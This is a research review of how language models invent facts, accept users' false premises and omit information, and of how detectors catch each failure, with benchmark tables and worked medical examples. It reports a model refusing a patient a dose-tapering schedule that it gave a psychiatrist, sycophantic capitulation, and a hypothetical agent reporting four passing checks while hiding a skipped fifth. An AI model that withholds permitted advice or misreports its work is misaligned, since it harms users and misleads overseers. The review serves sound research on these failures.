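GPT-5.1 took a version of the test that allows for this. The reviewer could see the rule and all 15 candidate words, so it only had to scan them for omissions. It caught 94% of planted additions and 64% of planted deletions, but it also deleted words from 64% of correct lists and added words to 54% of them. Subtracting these false alarms leaves a margin of 30 percentage points for additions and 9 points for deletions, and the 9 points could be due to chance. The problem therefore persists even when the reviewer can see every candidate, at least in this kind of open-ended review. Methods that work better give the reviewer specific facts to check.

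### Length, position and importance

Long inputs, or inputs with many facts, may cause omissions by giving the model more to keep track of. In the ChatGPT-4 study, the share of facts that all three notes got right was lower for longer transcripts and for appointments with more facts. Both correlations were borderline, and 14 appointments are too few to show whether length or the number of facts matters more. The results also don't show whether the model is more likely to omit facts from the middle of a conversation.

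Models may also leave things out because their outputs are short. In Anderson and colleagues' audit, the free scribe's notes averaged 271 words and left out 34% of the key facts, while the four commercial scribes' notes averaged 446 to 516 words and left out 13% to 19%. But the free scribe also got more facts wrong, so it may have been worse overall. Among the commercial scribes, the one with the shortest notes left out the least. A shorter note is therefore not necessarily less complete, though training that makes answers shorter can still cause omissions.

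A model may also have a poor sense of what matters. If that were the main cause, and its sense of importance were stable, it should leave out the same facts each time. ChatGPT-4 often didn't. It reported 53% of the facts correctly in all three notes from the same transcript, and nearly 30% in only one or two of them. Many of the facts it dropped were therefore ones that it could include and sometimes did. (Kernberg and colleagues made the three requests in the same chat, so earlier notes may have influenced later ones.)

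The five scribes also failed on different facts. Only 4% of the key facts were missing or wrong in all five notes, while 60% were right in some notes and missing or wrong in others. A shared misjudgment about which facts matter can't explain most of these failures, though each product could misjudge importance in its own way.

Models' judgement of importance probably plays some part in what they leave out. In the ChatGPT-4 study, about a sixth of the facts were not correct in any of the three notes. The model got a median of 87% of examination findings and test results correct, compared with 64% of the patient's history. This may be because a medical note has an obvious place for a blood pressure reading, whereas the writer has to decide which parts of a patient's story to keep. Fox and colleagues found that models often disagree about which details matter unless they have a written standard.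 None of this shows that poor judgement of importance caused a particular omission. To test that, researchers would have to change how much a fact matters while keeping its wording and position the same, and see whether the model is more likely to include it when it matters more.

### Does the model lose the fact before it writes?

A model may leave out a fact because something displaces it on the way to the output. *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* (2026) provides some evidence on this from models that summarised English news articles in other languages. Ryu, Liu and colleagues used the "logit lens", which converts the activations at each layer into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last. This gives a rough picture of which words the model is moving towards at each stage.

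The researchers extracted factual details, such as numbers and dates, and compared the hallucinated ones with the omitted ones. They called a detail hallucinated if it appeared in the model's summary but in neither the article nor a reference summary, and omitted if it appeared in the reference summary but not in the model's.

Hallucinated details became probable in the models' later layers. In Qwen3.5-9B, their probability rose gradually up to layer 28 and then jumped at layer 29, where the summary in the target language also took shape. The smaller Qwen model and Tiny Aya showed the same pattern at other layers. The probability of omitted details stayed close to zero at most layers, with no clear rise and fall.

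This is weak evidence against the idea that the models nearly wrote the missing facts and lost them at the last moment, because part of the difference is built into the comparison. A hallucinated detail is one that the model wrote, so it has to become probable by the final layer, while an omitted one doesn't. Ryu and colleagues also averaged the probabilities over the whole summary, so a date that was briefly a strong candidate in one sentence would hardly show up in the average.

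Another limit of the logit lens is that it detects only information in a form close to the model's next word. A model could represent the fact that the patient's kidneys work poorly without being about to output it. A probe trained to detect that representation would be a better test. The idea that models hold the missing content internally and lose it before output is still a conjecture, and the little evidence available is against it.

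### Withholding information from some users

Sometimes a model gives information to one person but not to another. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) has 22 pairs of medical questions, each with a version from a patient and a version from a doctor. In one pair, the patient can't see a psychiatrist for six weeks and has only ten days' supply of alprazolam (Xanax), a sedative that is dangerous to stop suddenly. In all five graded replies, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose, but it gave one in all five when a psychiatrist asked about the same situation.

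Across five models, patients received 69% of the essential advice that was likely to conflict with safety training, and doctors received 82%. For other essential advice, patients received 71% and doctors 73%. Gringras suggests that safety training may penalise dangerous statements much more than dangerous omissions, which would teach a model to withhold information when it is unsure.

The results show that missing knowledge can't explain every gap, but they don't establish that safety training is responsible. Gringras ranked the models by how much safety training they seemed to have had, and the ranking did not predict the size of the gap, although five models are too few for a good test. The gap also varied with the grader. On a 0-to-4 scale of harm from omission, it averaged 0.38 when Claude Opus 4.6 graded the replies and 0.07, too small to distinguish from zero, when GPT-5.2 graded a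 different sample. The paired questions also differed in wording and clinical details, not only in the user's apparent profession.

Many of these replies openly refuse to give information, so they are not omissions in the sense used here. Claude told the patient, "I won't give you a self-taper schedule". This refusal may be harmful, but the patient knows what is missing and can look for it elsewhere. A reply that discussed withdrawal in general terms and silently left out the schedule would be an omission. Gringras's harm score covers both, so it doesn't show how often models withhold information without saying so.

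### True facts chosen to fit a false belief

The omissions described so far leave a gap in what the user knows. If the missing facts all count against a false belief, an answer can also strengthen that belief without stating anything false.

Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that a new pill causes headaches. If it does, 60% of people who take it will report one, and if it doesn't, 20% will. A model has 100 reports, 20 of which mention a headache. It shows the user five of those 20.

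A user who takes the five reports for a random sample will reason that each one is three times as likely if the pill causes headaches as if it doesn't (60% against 20%). Five such reports multiply the odds by 3⁵ = 243, so the user's confidence rises from 50% to 99.6%. The user reasons correctly but is wrong about how the model chose the reports. If the model would have picked five headache reports in either case, they are no evidence, and the user should have stayed at 50%. The full set of 100 reports would have almost ruled out the user's theory.

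This kind of selective truth combines omission with acceptance of a false premise. If a user asks, "Why does this pill give people headaches?", an answer that quotes the five reports without challenging the question accepts its false premise. The answer invents nothing, but it omits the overall rate, which a competent answer to "Does this pill cause headaches?" would have to include. Both failures have the same source here, because the user's belief determines which facts the model leaves out.

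All five reports are real, so checking each claim would not reveal the problem. Adding "these are 5 of the 20 headache reports among 100" would largely fix it, because the user could then see how the model chose them. A model can also mislead in this way without any tendency to flatter the user. A search for "pill headaches" will mostly return reports of headaches, so even a faithful summary of the results would be misleading.

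The effect on a user who trusts the sample follows from the arithmetic, but how often models select facts this way is much less certain. Sathyanathan and colleagues reported 43%, but that figure also includes misrepresented facts.

An AI agent's report on its own work could mislead in a similar way. Suppose an agent has to run five checks on some software, but it runs only four, which all pass, and skips the fifth. If it reports only that four checks passed, the report is true, but a user who doesn't know there should have been five will think the work is complete. The log of a long task resembles a long transcript, so the agent may fail to list the skipped check. Training could also be responsible if it rewards reports that make the work look successful. Both explanations are conjectures, since the studies of notes, advice and word lists did not test agents' reports. A useful first step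 would be to apply the knowledge test described earlier by asking the agent which checks it skipped.

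## Do the three share one mechanism inside the model?

A model may invent a fact because it never learned the right one, accept a false premise because of how the user worded a task, and leave something out because listing items is harder than recognising them. One internal process could still contribute to all three failures. For example, a strong tendency to produce answers that look complete could lead a model to make up an HbA1c result, accept an allergy that the patient doesn't have, and omit a complication such as poor kidney function.

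"One mechanism" could mean a shared representation, so that similar activations accompany two failures and a probe trained on one also detects the other. It could also mean a shared cause, so that changing one part of the model changes how often both failures happen, or a shared origin in training, such as a reward that encourages both.

Detecting a behaviour from a model's activations doesn't establish that steering those activations will change it. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), probes on the feedforward layers accurately classified whether a model was giving in to a user's challenge, but steering the model along the directions those probes found often changed its behaviour very little. Steering the attention heads worked better.

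The standard test for separate processes in cognitive science is a double dissociation, which Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) apply to language models in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*. In the metformin example, researchers would need one intervention that stops the model from accepting the false allergy while it still invents blood-test results, and another that does the reverse. Either intervention alone isn't enough, because a single process could produce both failures and one could be easier to stop than the other.

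### Neurons that predict false answers

The main experimental evidence for a common mechanism comes from *H-Neurons*, in which Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied six open-weight models. They asked each model trivia questions from the public TriviaQA set, ten times each. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without ever saying it didn't know. They then measured how much each neuron, a single unit in a feedforward layer, contributed to its layer's output while the model wrote the words that gave the answer.

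Finally, they trained a linear classifier to recognise the wrong answers from these measurements, with a penalty that pushed most neurons' weights to zero. They named the neurons with positive weights "H-Neurons", for hallucination. The classifiers used between 0.001% and 0.035% of each model's neurons.

The table shows the share of answers the classifiers labelled correctly, with the result for the same number of randomly chosen neurons in brackets.

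| Model | Trivia | Biomedical questions | Questions about invented things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78.4% (61.7%) | 75.5% (59.4%) | 91.1% (80.9%) |
| Mistral Small 24B | 81.0% (61.1%) | 69.5% (52.8%) | 86.6% (57.4%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9% (62.0%) | 71.0% (56.0%) | 71.9% (56.9%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6% (65.2%) | 72.0% (61.8%) | 95.9% (58.2%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1% (56.1%) | 66.0% (52.9%) | 43.1% (50.6%) |
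| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% (68.4%) | 74.3% (66.9%) | 96.7% (69.6%) |

The classifiers were trained only on trivia, so the biomedical results show that the signal isn't specific to one subject. The questions about invented things had the form "Who manufactures the medicine volor pri octacap?" Gao and colleagues treat these as a test of fabrication, but a model that names a manufacturer has also accepted the false premise that the medicine exists. Five of the six classifiers did well on these questions, which mix the two failures, but the one for Llama 3.1 8B did worse than random neurons.

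### Does changing these neurons change acceptance too?

Gao and colleagues next multiplied the activations of the H-Neurons by factors from 0, which switches them off, to 3. They measured four kinds of behaviour that they group together as "over-compliance":

- answering a question that rests on a false assumption, such as one about cats' feathers
- adopting false information from a supplied text
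- abandoning a correct answer when the user says "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"
- following harmful instructions

All four generally became more common as the factor increased, though not always steadily. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, giving way to pushback became more common at first and then less so. The average slope was about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit of the factor, raising it from 0 to 3 added roughly 7 to 9 points.

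Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons promote compliance in general, and that inventing an answer is one form of compliance, since the user expects an answer and the model supplies one. This conclusion would also help explain correction suppression, where a model accepts a false premise inside a task but corrects it when the premise appears on its own. It also fits the earlier finding that Claude's "can't answer" features are active both when it declines an unfamiliar question and when it questions a premise.

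But the four tests don't separate acceptance from invention very well. A model can't describe a cat's feathers without making something up, so neurons that promoted only invention would also raise the score for false assumptions. The pushback test has a similar problem, because the user disputes the answer without suggesting another, so a model that gives in has to come up with a wrong answer itself.

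The test with supplied texts is cleaner because the text already contains the falsehood. But users sometimes want the model to follow the text, as in the earlier experiment where models had to turn lists of false statements into sentences. A better test would use questions like the one about metformin, where accepting the premise doesn't require inventing anything.

Gao and colleagues also scaled all the selected neurons together, so the group could appear to have one function even if some neurons affected invention and others affected compliance. They describe a comparison with random neurons for detection but not for the scaling experiment, so some of the change could come from disturbing the model in general.

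To find out when in training the H-Neurons arise, the researchers took the classifiers from the finished assistants and applied them to the raw models those assistants were built from. The classifiers still distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and in most models the later training had changed the H-Neurons' weights less than those of other neurons. This suggests that the signal for wrong answers already exists after pretraining, as we would expect from the statistical account of invention. But the researchers didn't test whether the raw models accept users' mistakes, so the evidence doesn't show that this tendency arises at the same stage.

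### What a replication found

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. The classifier could still detect wrong answers. In Gemma, its AUROC was 0.811 on trivia, 0.974 on biomedical questions and 0.628 on questions from web searches. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer above a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would score 0.5.

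The particular neurons mattered much less than the original paper suggests. The method selected 22 neurons across the three sets of questions, and 19 of them had a close substitute, an unselected neuron whose activity correlated at more than 0.7 with the selected neuron's. When several neurons carry much the same information, the classifier's penalty tends to keep only one, and small changes in the data can alter which one it keeps.

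No neuron appeared in all three selections. A classifier trained on the web questions scored 0.809 on the biomedical ones, although the two selections shared no neurons. The signal that an answer is wrong therefore seems to be spread over many neurons, with each search finding a few of them.

Switching off the nine neurons selected for trivia lowered Gemma's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, a statistically significant drop of 2.4 points. Switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so only about one point of the drop may be specific to the selected neurons. For MedGemma on biomedical questions, the drop was 0.9 points.

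If these neurons cause false answers, it is also puzzling that accuracy fell without them. The grading rule counted a refusal as a wrong answer, so accuracy alone can't show whether the model refused more often, which would support the idea of over-compliance, or made more mistakes, which would not. Cavus and colleagues didn't test false premises, pushback or harmful requests, so they neither confirmed nor refuted the claim about compliance.

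### Could the same incentives produce both?

The rewards that a model receives during training could also be a common cause. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Epistemic Traps* with a simple mathematical model, in which a learner can either agree with a mistaken user or correct the mistake. Raters approve of agreement with probability *p*<sub>S</sub> and of correction with probability *p*<sub>H</sub>. The learner doesn't know these probabilities and can estimate only one number, *θ*, for how often raters approve of agreement. It assumes that they approve of correction with probability 1 − *θ*.

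If the learner agrees in a share *π* of cases, the estimate that best fits its experience is

> *θ*\* = *π* *p*<sub>S</sub> + (1 − *π*)(1 − *p*<sub>H</sub>)

and it prefers to agree whenever *θ*\* is above one half.

Suppose raters approve of 60% of agreements and 80% of corrections. A learner that always agrees gets 60% approval and infers that corrections would get 40%, so it keeps agreeing. One that always corrects gets 80% approval, infers that agreement would get 20%, and keeps correcting. Either habit can persist, even though corrections get more approval. The tipping point is 75% agreement, where *θ*\* is one half.

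| Approval of agreement | Approval of correction | Outcome for this learner | Outcome with separate, accurate estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | Corrects | Corrects |
| 80% | 30% | Agrees | Agrees |
| 60% | 80% | Either, depending on its earlier habit | Corrects |
| 30% | 40% | Keeps switching | Corrects |

This learner is therefore guaranteed to correct the user only if raters approve of corrections more than half the time and of agreement less than half the time, not merely if they approve of corrections more often than agreement.

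Xu and colleagues then replace "agree" with "write a fluent falsehood" and "correct" with "write the truth, perhaps less fluently". This changes the learner's error from treating agreement as honesty to treating fluency as accuracy, but every equation stays the same. They conclude that hallucination and sycophancy have the same formal structure.

The algebra is right, but the equivalence follows from describing both failures as a choice between two actions with one shared estimate. The same substitution would work for omission, if a short answer that looks complete replaced agreement and a longer, complete answer replaced correction. The argument shows that similar mistakes about rewards could sustain each failure, but not whether the failures use the same parts of a model or whether removing one would remove the others.

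The experiments test only part of the argument. Xu and colleagues gave models from six families queries containing factual errors and let them choose repeatedly between agreeing with the error and correcting it. The prompt listed the ten most recent choices and rewards. The results largely matched the predictions, including frequent switching when both approval rates were low. However, the models reacted to rewards in a prompt, whereas the theory concerns habits acquired in training. Xu and colleagues also used the same set-up to represent both sycophancy and hallucination, so the experiments can't show that the two behave alike.

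### Agreeing with a mistake is separable from praise

The evidence for separate mechanisms comes mostly from work on sycophancy. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compares three behaviours: agreeing with a user's false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. In a typical example, the user says "I believe 18 − 12 = 5" and asks for the answer. The study used only questions that the model answered correctly when the user offered no opinion, so agreeing with the false claim counts here as accepting a false premise despite being able to give the right answer. Praise is not one of the three failures this report covers.

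The steering direction for each behaviour was the average difference in activations between examples with and without it. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for agreeing with true claims and agreeing with false claims were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25 they were almost unrelated, with a similarity of 0.07. The direction for praise had little similarity to either at any depth.

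The researchers then steered the models along each direction. The table shows the average change over all layers, in percentage points.

| Model | Behaviour steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Agreeing with false claims | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Agreeing with true claims | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Agreeing with false claims | 10.4 | 1.5 |
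| Qwen3-4B | Agreeing with true claims | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Agreeing with false claims | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Agreeing with true claims | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

This is good evidence that agreement and praise are separable. The evidence that the two kinds of agreement are separable from each other is weaker, because before steering the models agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones. A general push towards agreement would therefore have raised only agreement with false claims, and a general push away from it would have lowered only agreement with true ones. The researchers steered in these two directions, so a single tendency to agree could have produced both results.

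A harder test avoids some of this problem. On questions about common misconceptions, Qwen3-30B agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its answers before steering, so steering could raise or lower that rate. Steering this behaviour affected it 4.5 times as much as it affected the other behaviours. For agreement with true claims, the ratio was 2.9.

Vennemeyer and colleagues also tested conversations in which a user keeps pressing a question with a false presupposition. Steering the model towards agreement with false claims made it stop objecting 0.26 turns earlier, on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 0.02 turns when they steered it towards agreement with true claims. But both kinds of steering had similar effects on how often the model changed its position, with increases of 0.14 and 0.10 respectively.

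None of these tests covers a model inventing something when the user has made no false claim. The direction for false agreement might partly reflect that the model is writing something that information available to it suggests is false. If so, the direction could also be active during some kinds of invention. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how it relates to honesty and deception.

### The answer can depend on the model

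Baez and colleagues divided sycophancy differently. In half of their conversations, the model corrects a false claim, then gives in when the user objects. In the other half, it stays neutral on a matter of opinion, then adopts the user's view. Only the first kind involves a false premise. The researchers trained probes on each kind and tested them on both kinds, measuring AUROC.

| Model | Probe trained on | Tested on facts | Tested on opinions |
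|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Opinions | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Facts | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Opinions | 0.70 | 0.92 |

In Gemma, a probe trained on one kind of giving in, on facts or on opinions, worked nearly as well on the other, and the two steering directions were similar, with a cosine of 0.84. In Llama, the probes transferred poorly and the cosine was −0.11. Steering Llama with the matching direction changed its rate of giving in by 22 points for facts and 59 for opinions, but steering with the other direction changed the rates by only 11 and 19. The two behaviours seem to share much of their mechanism in Gemma and much less in Llama, so a result from one model may not apply to another, even for closely related failures.

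Representations can also differ while the computation behind them is largely the same. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) instructed Gemma 2 9B to agree out of warmth, a desire for approval or a desire to avoid conflict, in 948 situations. From layer 14 onwards, a probe could tell the three kinds of agreement apart perfectly.

Much of that could come from a probe simply recognising the instructions. The researchers therefore removed them and used situations that created the pressure instead. A probe still reached 96.7%, although the wording of the situations may have helped it too. But of the 96 attention heads tested, 26 mattered more for agreement out of warmth than for the other two kinds, and none mattered specifically for either of those. All three kinds also shared one dominant direction and differed mainly in smaller components.

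If invention and premise acceptance shared part of a mechanism, a probe could easily tell them apart even though intervening on that part would change both. Researchers therefore need evidence from interventions as well as probes to claim that two failures are separate.

### Two controls for a medical model

*Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) appears to provide that evidence directly for hallucination and sycophancy. Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues built separate controls for the two in models that answer questions about patient records. They found attention heads associated with each behaviour, calculated a steering direction for each head, and trained two detectors to determine when to apply the steering.

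The researchers scored how separate the two controls were on a scale from 0 to 100. For the attention heads, where 100 means no overlap, Gemma 3 12B scored 85.71 and MedGemma 1.5 4B scored 97.62. When the researchers turned on one control at a time and measured its effect on both behaviours, the scores fell to 50.00 and 79.31. In Gemma especially, steering one behaviour still affected the other. The high scores for the heads are also weaker evidence of separation than they seem, because two small groups picked from many heads would seldom overlap much even by chance.

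A bigger problem is that the labels overlap. In one example, the record lists a patient under general medicine. In the "hallucination" prompt, the user claims that the record lists endocrinology and that the model's earlier answer is wrong. In the "sycophancy" prompt, the user makes the same false claim and also tells the model to change its answer and agree. Both prompts test whether the model accepts something false from the user, and they differ mainly in the added pressure.

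The training examples have the same feature. In one, the record lists an allergy to the painkiller Percocet, but the user says the patient is allergic to naproxen, a different painkiller, and the "hallucinating" answer agrees. This is the same kind of mistake as accepting the metformin allergy. The hallucination detector also looks for a false claim in the user's latest message, so it isn't designed to detect when a model makes up an HbA1c value in reply to a question that contains no false claim.

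The results therefore suggest that false claims and social pressure are partly separable, which fits the earlier finding that models can respond differently to a wrong source than to a wrong user. They don't separate invention from premise acceptance. The controls did work well for their intended purpose. Across 600 series of increasingly insistent messages, steering made MedGemma hold out longer in 551 and give in earlier in 12.

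### Vectors named after traits

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea of subtracting averages to character traits. Their method, persona vectors, automates the search for a direction that researchers can use to monitor a trait or change its strength, according to Vennemeyer and colleagues. Later work with such vectors covers hallucination and sycophancy, among other traits. *Steering at the Source* (2026) defines hallucination as fabricating facts to appear knowledgeable, which is close to confabulation. It defines sycophancy as trying to satisfy the user through praise and agreement, two behaviours that Vennemeyer and colleagues could steer separately.

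Having a separate vector for each trait doesn't mean the traits are independent. To test this, researchers have to apply the hallucination vector and measure sycophancy, then do the reverse. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that hallucination and sycophancy were among the easiest behaviours to change, and that vectors raised hallucination scores by over 60 points more than prompting did. This shows that the vectors are powerful, but each could still affect several traits at once.

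An experiment on other traits shows why the cross-check matters. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) tested five vectors, including ones for persistence and for judging risk, and all five mainly made the model act more independently and defer less. The persistence vector changed independence by 1.29 standard deviations and persistence by only 0.52. Someone who measured each vector only on its own trait could have concluded that the model had five separate controls.

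An experiment can also make two separate mechanisms look like one. Vennemeyer and colleagues point out that if the examples for a trait mix two behaviours, the average difference between examples will usually overlap with the directions for both. Steering along that difference then changes both behaviours, even if their mechanisms are separate. The same problem could affect H-Neurons, because consistently wrong trivia answers may include both guesses and facts that a model learned wrongly.

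The way researchers measure behaviour can also create an apparent effect. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested steering on questions with two answers, A and B, one of which was sycophantic. Part of the apparent change in how often models chose the sycophantic answer was a push towards one of the letters. This push disappeared when the researchers steered only the model's own turn. Two models still showed a small effect in the expected direction, and the third showed none.

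### Where omission fits

Neither the H-Neuron experiments nor the studies of separate sycophancy directions measured omission. The layer-by-layer study of summaries compared omitted details with hallucinated ones, but it didn't involve false premises. The limited evidence for a common mechanism therefore covers only invention and premise acceptance.

Over-compliance could make omissions either more or less common. A more compliant model might follow a request for brevity too strictly and drop the patient's kidney function, or it might include more of what could be useful to the doctor. Premise acceptance seems more likely to share a mechanism with selective omission that favours the user's beliefs than with the loss of a fact from a long transcript, but this is a guess.

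Researchers could test this by scaling the H-Neurons in a model and giving it three kinds of task: answering ordinary questions about obscure facts, where it has to guess or abstain; answering false-premise questions like the one about metformin; and summarising accurate records for which doctors had listed the essential facts in advance. Scaling random neurons by the same amounts would show how much of any change came merely from disturbing the model. If scaling the H-Neurons raised invention and acceptance together but left omission level, the first two would share a causal influence that the third lacked.

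## How is each failure detected, and why does a detector for one miss another?

Each of the three failures takes a different comparison to detect, even if they share a cause inside the model. A checker finds invented content by comparing the answer with the evidence. To find an accepted false premise, it also has to check the user's message, where the falsehood came from. It can find an omission only by comparing the answer with a list of what the answer had to contain. Most detectors make just one of these comparisons, which explains most of the failures they miss.

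### Checking an answer claim by claim

The most direct way to detect invention is to split an answer into single claims and look each one up. In the answer that invented a blood-test result, a checker finds support in the record for the claim that Dr Hall stopped metformin because of the patient's kidneys. It flags the claim that the patient's last HbA1c was 8.9%, because nothing in the record supports it.

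Suppose the doctor asks what to prescribe "since it was stopped for her allergy" and the model replies, "Semaglutide would suit her. Avoid any combination tablet that contains metformin." Both statements are correct, because her kidneys rule out metformin anyway. A claim checker would therefore find no error, even though the answer doesn't correct the doctor's belief in the allergy or mention her kidneys.

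If the answer states outright that she is allergic, a claim checker can catch the error, but only if it gives the record priority over the doctor's message. A checker that treats the whole conversation as evidence will find the allergy in that message and accept the claim.

### Measuring how much repeated answers disagree

Often there is no document to check against. Semantic entropy, the subject of a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Farquhar and colleagues, needs only the model itself. The detector asks the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning, so that "8.9%" and "Her last reading was 8.9 per cent" count as one answer. If a share *p*<sub>i</sub> of the answers falls into group *i*, the entropy is

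> *H* = −Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>i</sub>

It is zero when every answer means the same thing and rises as the answers spread out. With ten answers, the maximum is 3.32 bits.

Suppose someone asks for the patient's last HbA1c, which the record doesn't contain. Of ten answers, five give 8.9%, three give 7.8% and two give 9.4%. The entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 1.49 bits. A detector that flags entropy above 1 bit would catch this invention. The table adds other hypothetical cases.

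| What the ten answers do | Sizes of the groups | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Invent an HbA1c | 5, 3, 2 | 1.49 |
| All agree that her "allergy" rules out combination tablets | 10 | 0 |
| All recommend semaglutide without mentioning her kidneys | 10 | 0 |
| All recommend semaglutide, and four mention her kidneys | 6, 4 | 0.97 |

The false allergy passes the entropy check because the user supplied it, so it is the same every time. Entropy can catch an accepted premise when the model has to make up details to go with it, as probably happened in the audit of Apple's model. An invented answer also passes if the model gives it every time, for example because it learned a wrong fact.

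The last row suggests that repeated answers could reveal some omissions. ChatGPT-4's three notes on the same appointment often left out different facts, so comparing them might have recovered some missing facts. But an entropy score alone wouldn't show which note was incomplete, and comparing notes helps little when they all omit the same fact.

### When a true detail counts as an invention

Choosing the threshold for such a detector and measuring how well it works both require answers already labelled right or wrong. Researchers usually label them automatically, by comparing each answer with a short reference answer. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, found that this comparison often measures the wrong thing.

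Suppose the question is "Which drug did Dr Hall stop?", the reference answer is "metformin", and a model replies, "Metformin, a common diabetes drug." The extra detail is true but the reference doesn't support it, so the reply counts as a hallucination under a faithfulness criterion but not under a factual-correctness criterion. Faithfulness is a reasonable standard for a summary of a patient's record, but not for a general question with a one-word reference.

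Valjakka and colleagues took 300 questions from three public datasets and collected answers from three small models. One person labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness. A second person labelled 300 of them, and the two agreed well (kappa 0.808). Seven LLM judges then labelled the answers using differently worded criteria. The table shows the results for four of them, calculated from the paper's error counts.

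| Judge | Criterion | Correct answers wrongly flagged | False answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Faithfulness | 76% | 1% |
| GPT-5.4 | Factual correctness | 15% | 12% |
| GPT-5-mini | Faithfulness | 51% | 4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Factual correctness | 12% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Faithfulness | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Factual correctness | 11% | 14% |
| Llama 3 8B | Faithfulness | 43% | 27% |
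| Llama 3 8B | Factual correctness | 5% | 65% |

Judges flag harmless elaboration as hallucination, though GPT-5.4 was arguably applying its instructions strictly. The human annotator considered 147 of one model's answers correct, and GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of them. Removing the elaboration from a set of answers lowered the false-alarm rate from 52.9% to 23.2%. A longer, more structured faithfulness prompt made no detectable difference, which suggests that the criterion matters more than the amount of instruction.

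Changing the criterion also made every judge in the table miss more false answers. The change was still clearly worthwhile for the stronger judges, but Llama 3 8B mostly stopped flagging anything.

These labels can distort comparisons between detectors. In the semantic entropy paper, GPT-4 labelled sentence-length answers by whether they meant the same as the expected answer, without separately checking whether they were true. A strict faithfulness label would also penalise a model for correcting the user, if the correction is true but missing from the reference.

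### Testing what the question takes for granted

To detect premise acceptance, a checker can start with the question. It lists everything the user's message presupposes or asserts, then tests each item against the evidence. For the metformin question, the result would look like this:

| What the message takes for granted | What the record shows |
|---|---|
| The patient was taking metformin | True |
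| Somebody stopped it | True |
| She is allergic to it | False, she has no known allergies |
| The allergy was the reason for stopping | False, the reason was her kidneys |

The last step is to check whether the answer conflicts with the false items. This would catch the reply about semaglutide and combination tablets, which passed the claim check. LLM judges did this step well in the study of correction suppression, but the researchers already knew which premise was false.

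Without that knowledge, the detector may miss the false presupposition, or list it but wrongly accept it. It can also reject a true premise, which would make the model correct users who were right. Presuppositions should still be easier to find than omissions, because words such as "stopped", "since" and "why" signal many of them.

Another approach is to compare the model's answers to two prompts that differ only in framing. The model is given the doctor's question once as written and once without "since it was stopped for her allergy". If it cites an allergy in one answer and weak kidneys in the other, the framing has probably changed what it treats as true. Answers also vary by chance, so the comparison needs several samples of each version.

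The knowledge test from the first section can also serve as a detector. If the model answered the doctor as if she had an allergy, but answers that she has none when asked directly, the two answers contradict each other. This check needs no outside evidence, but it can't detect a false premise that the model also gets wrong when asked directly.

Neither approach checks for failures unrelated to the premise. If a model invents the same HbA1c value whether or not the doctor mentions an allergy, the paired answers agree. They also agree if both leave out the kidneys.

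### A benchmark of notes with one missing fact

To measure whether a detector can find omissions, researchers need texts in which an important fact is known to be missing. In their study of LLM judges, Fox and colleagues first considered using clinicians' own notes as the standard. All 98 notes they audited disagreed with the transcript in at least one material way, so the team built its own standard.

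A model extracted a list of facts from each transcript, the list went through three other model checks, and the researchers used it to repair the note. They then created a flawed copy of the repaired note by making a single change. In 298 of the benchmark's 500 pairs of notes, the flawed copy lacks a fact, and in the other 202 it contains something added or altered.

Removing a fact from a medical note was difficult because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. When the researchers tried to remove every trace of a fact, the checking models accepted only 71 of 126 attempts. The benchmark therefore also includes notes in which part or all of the fact still appears elsewhere.

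Fox and colleagues scored the judges in two ways. The first, paired discrimination, is the share of pairs in which the judge gives the flawed note a lower score than its clean copy. Ties count half, so guessing gives 0.5. This measures ability under ideal conditions, because in practice nobody has a clean copy. The second, which matters for practical use, is how often a judge flags a single flawed note and how often it flags a clean one by mistake.

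The main experiment compared eight versions of a judge built on one GPT model. Each version checked either faithfulness alone or both faithfulness and completeness, gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score out of 10, and ran either once or eight times with the results combined.

| Checks | Answer | Times asked | Paired, added or altered content | Paired, omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged |
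|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
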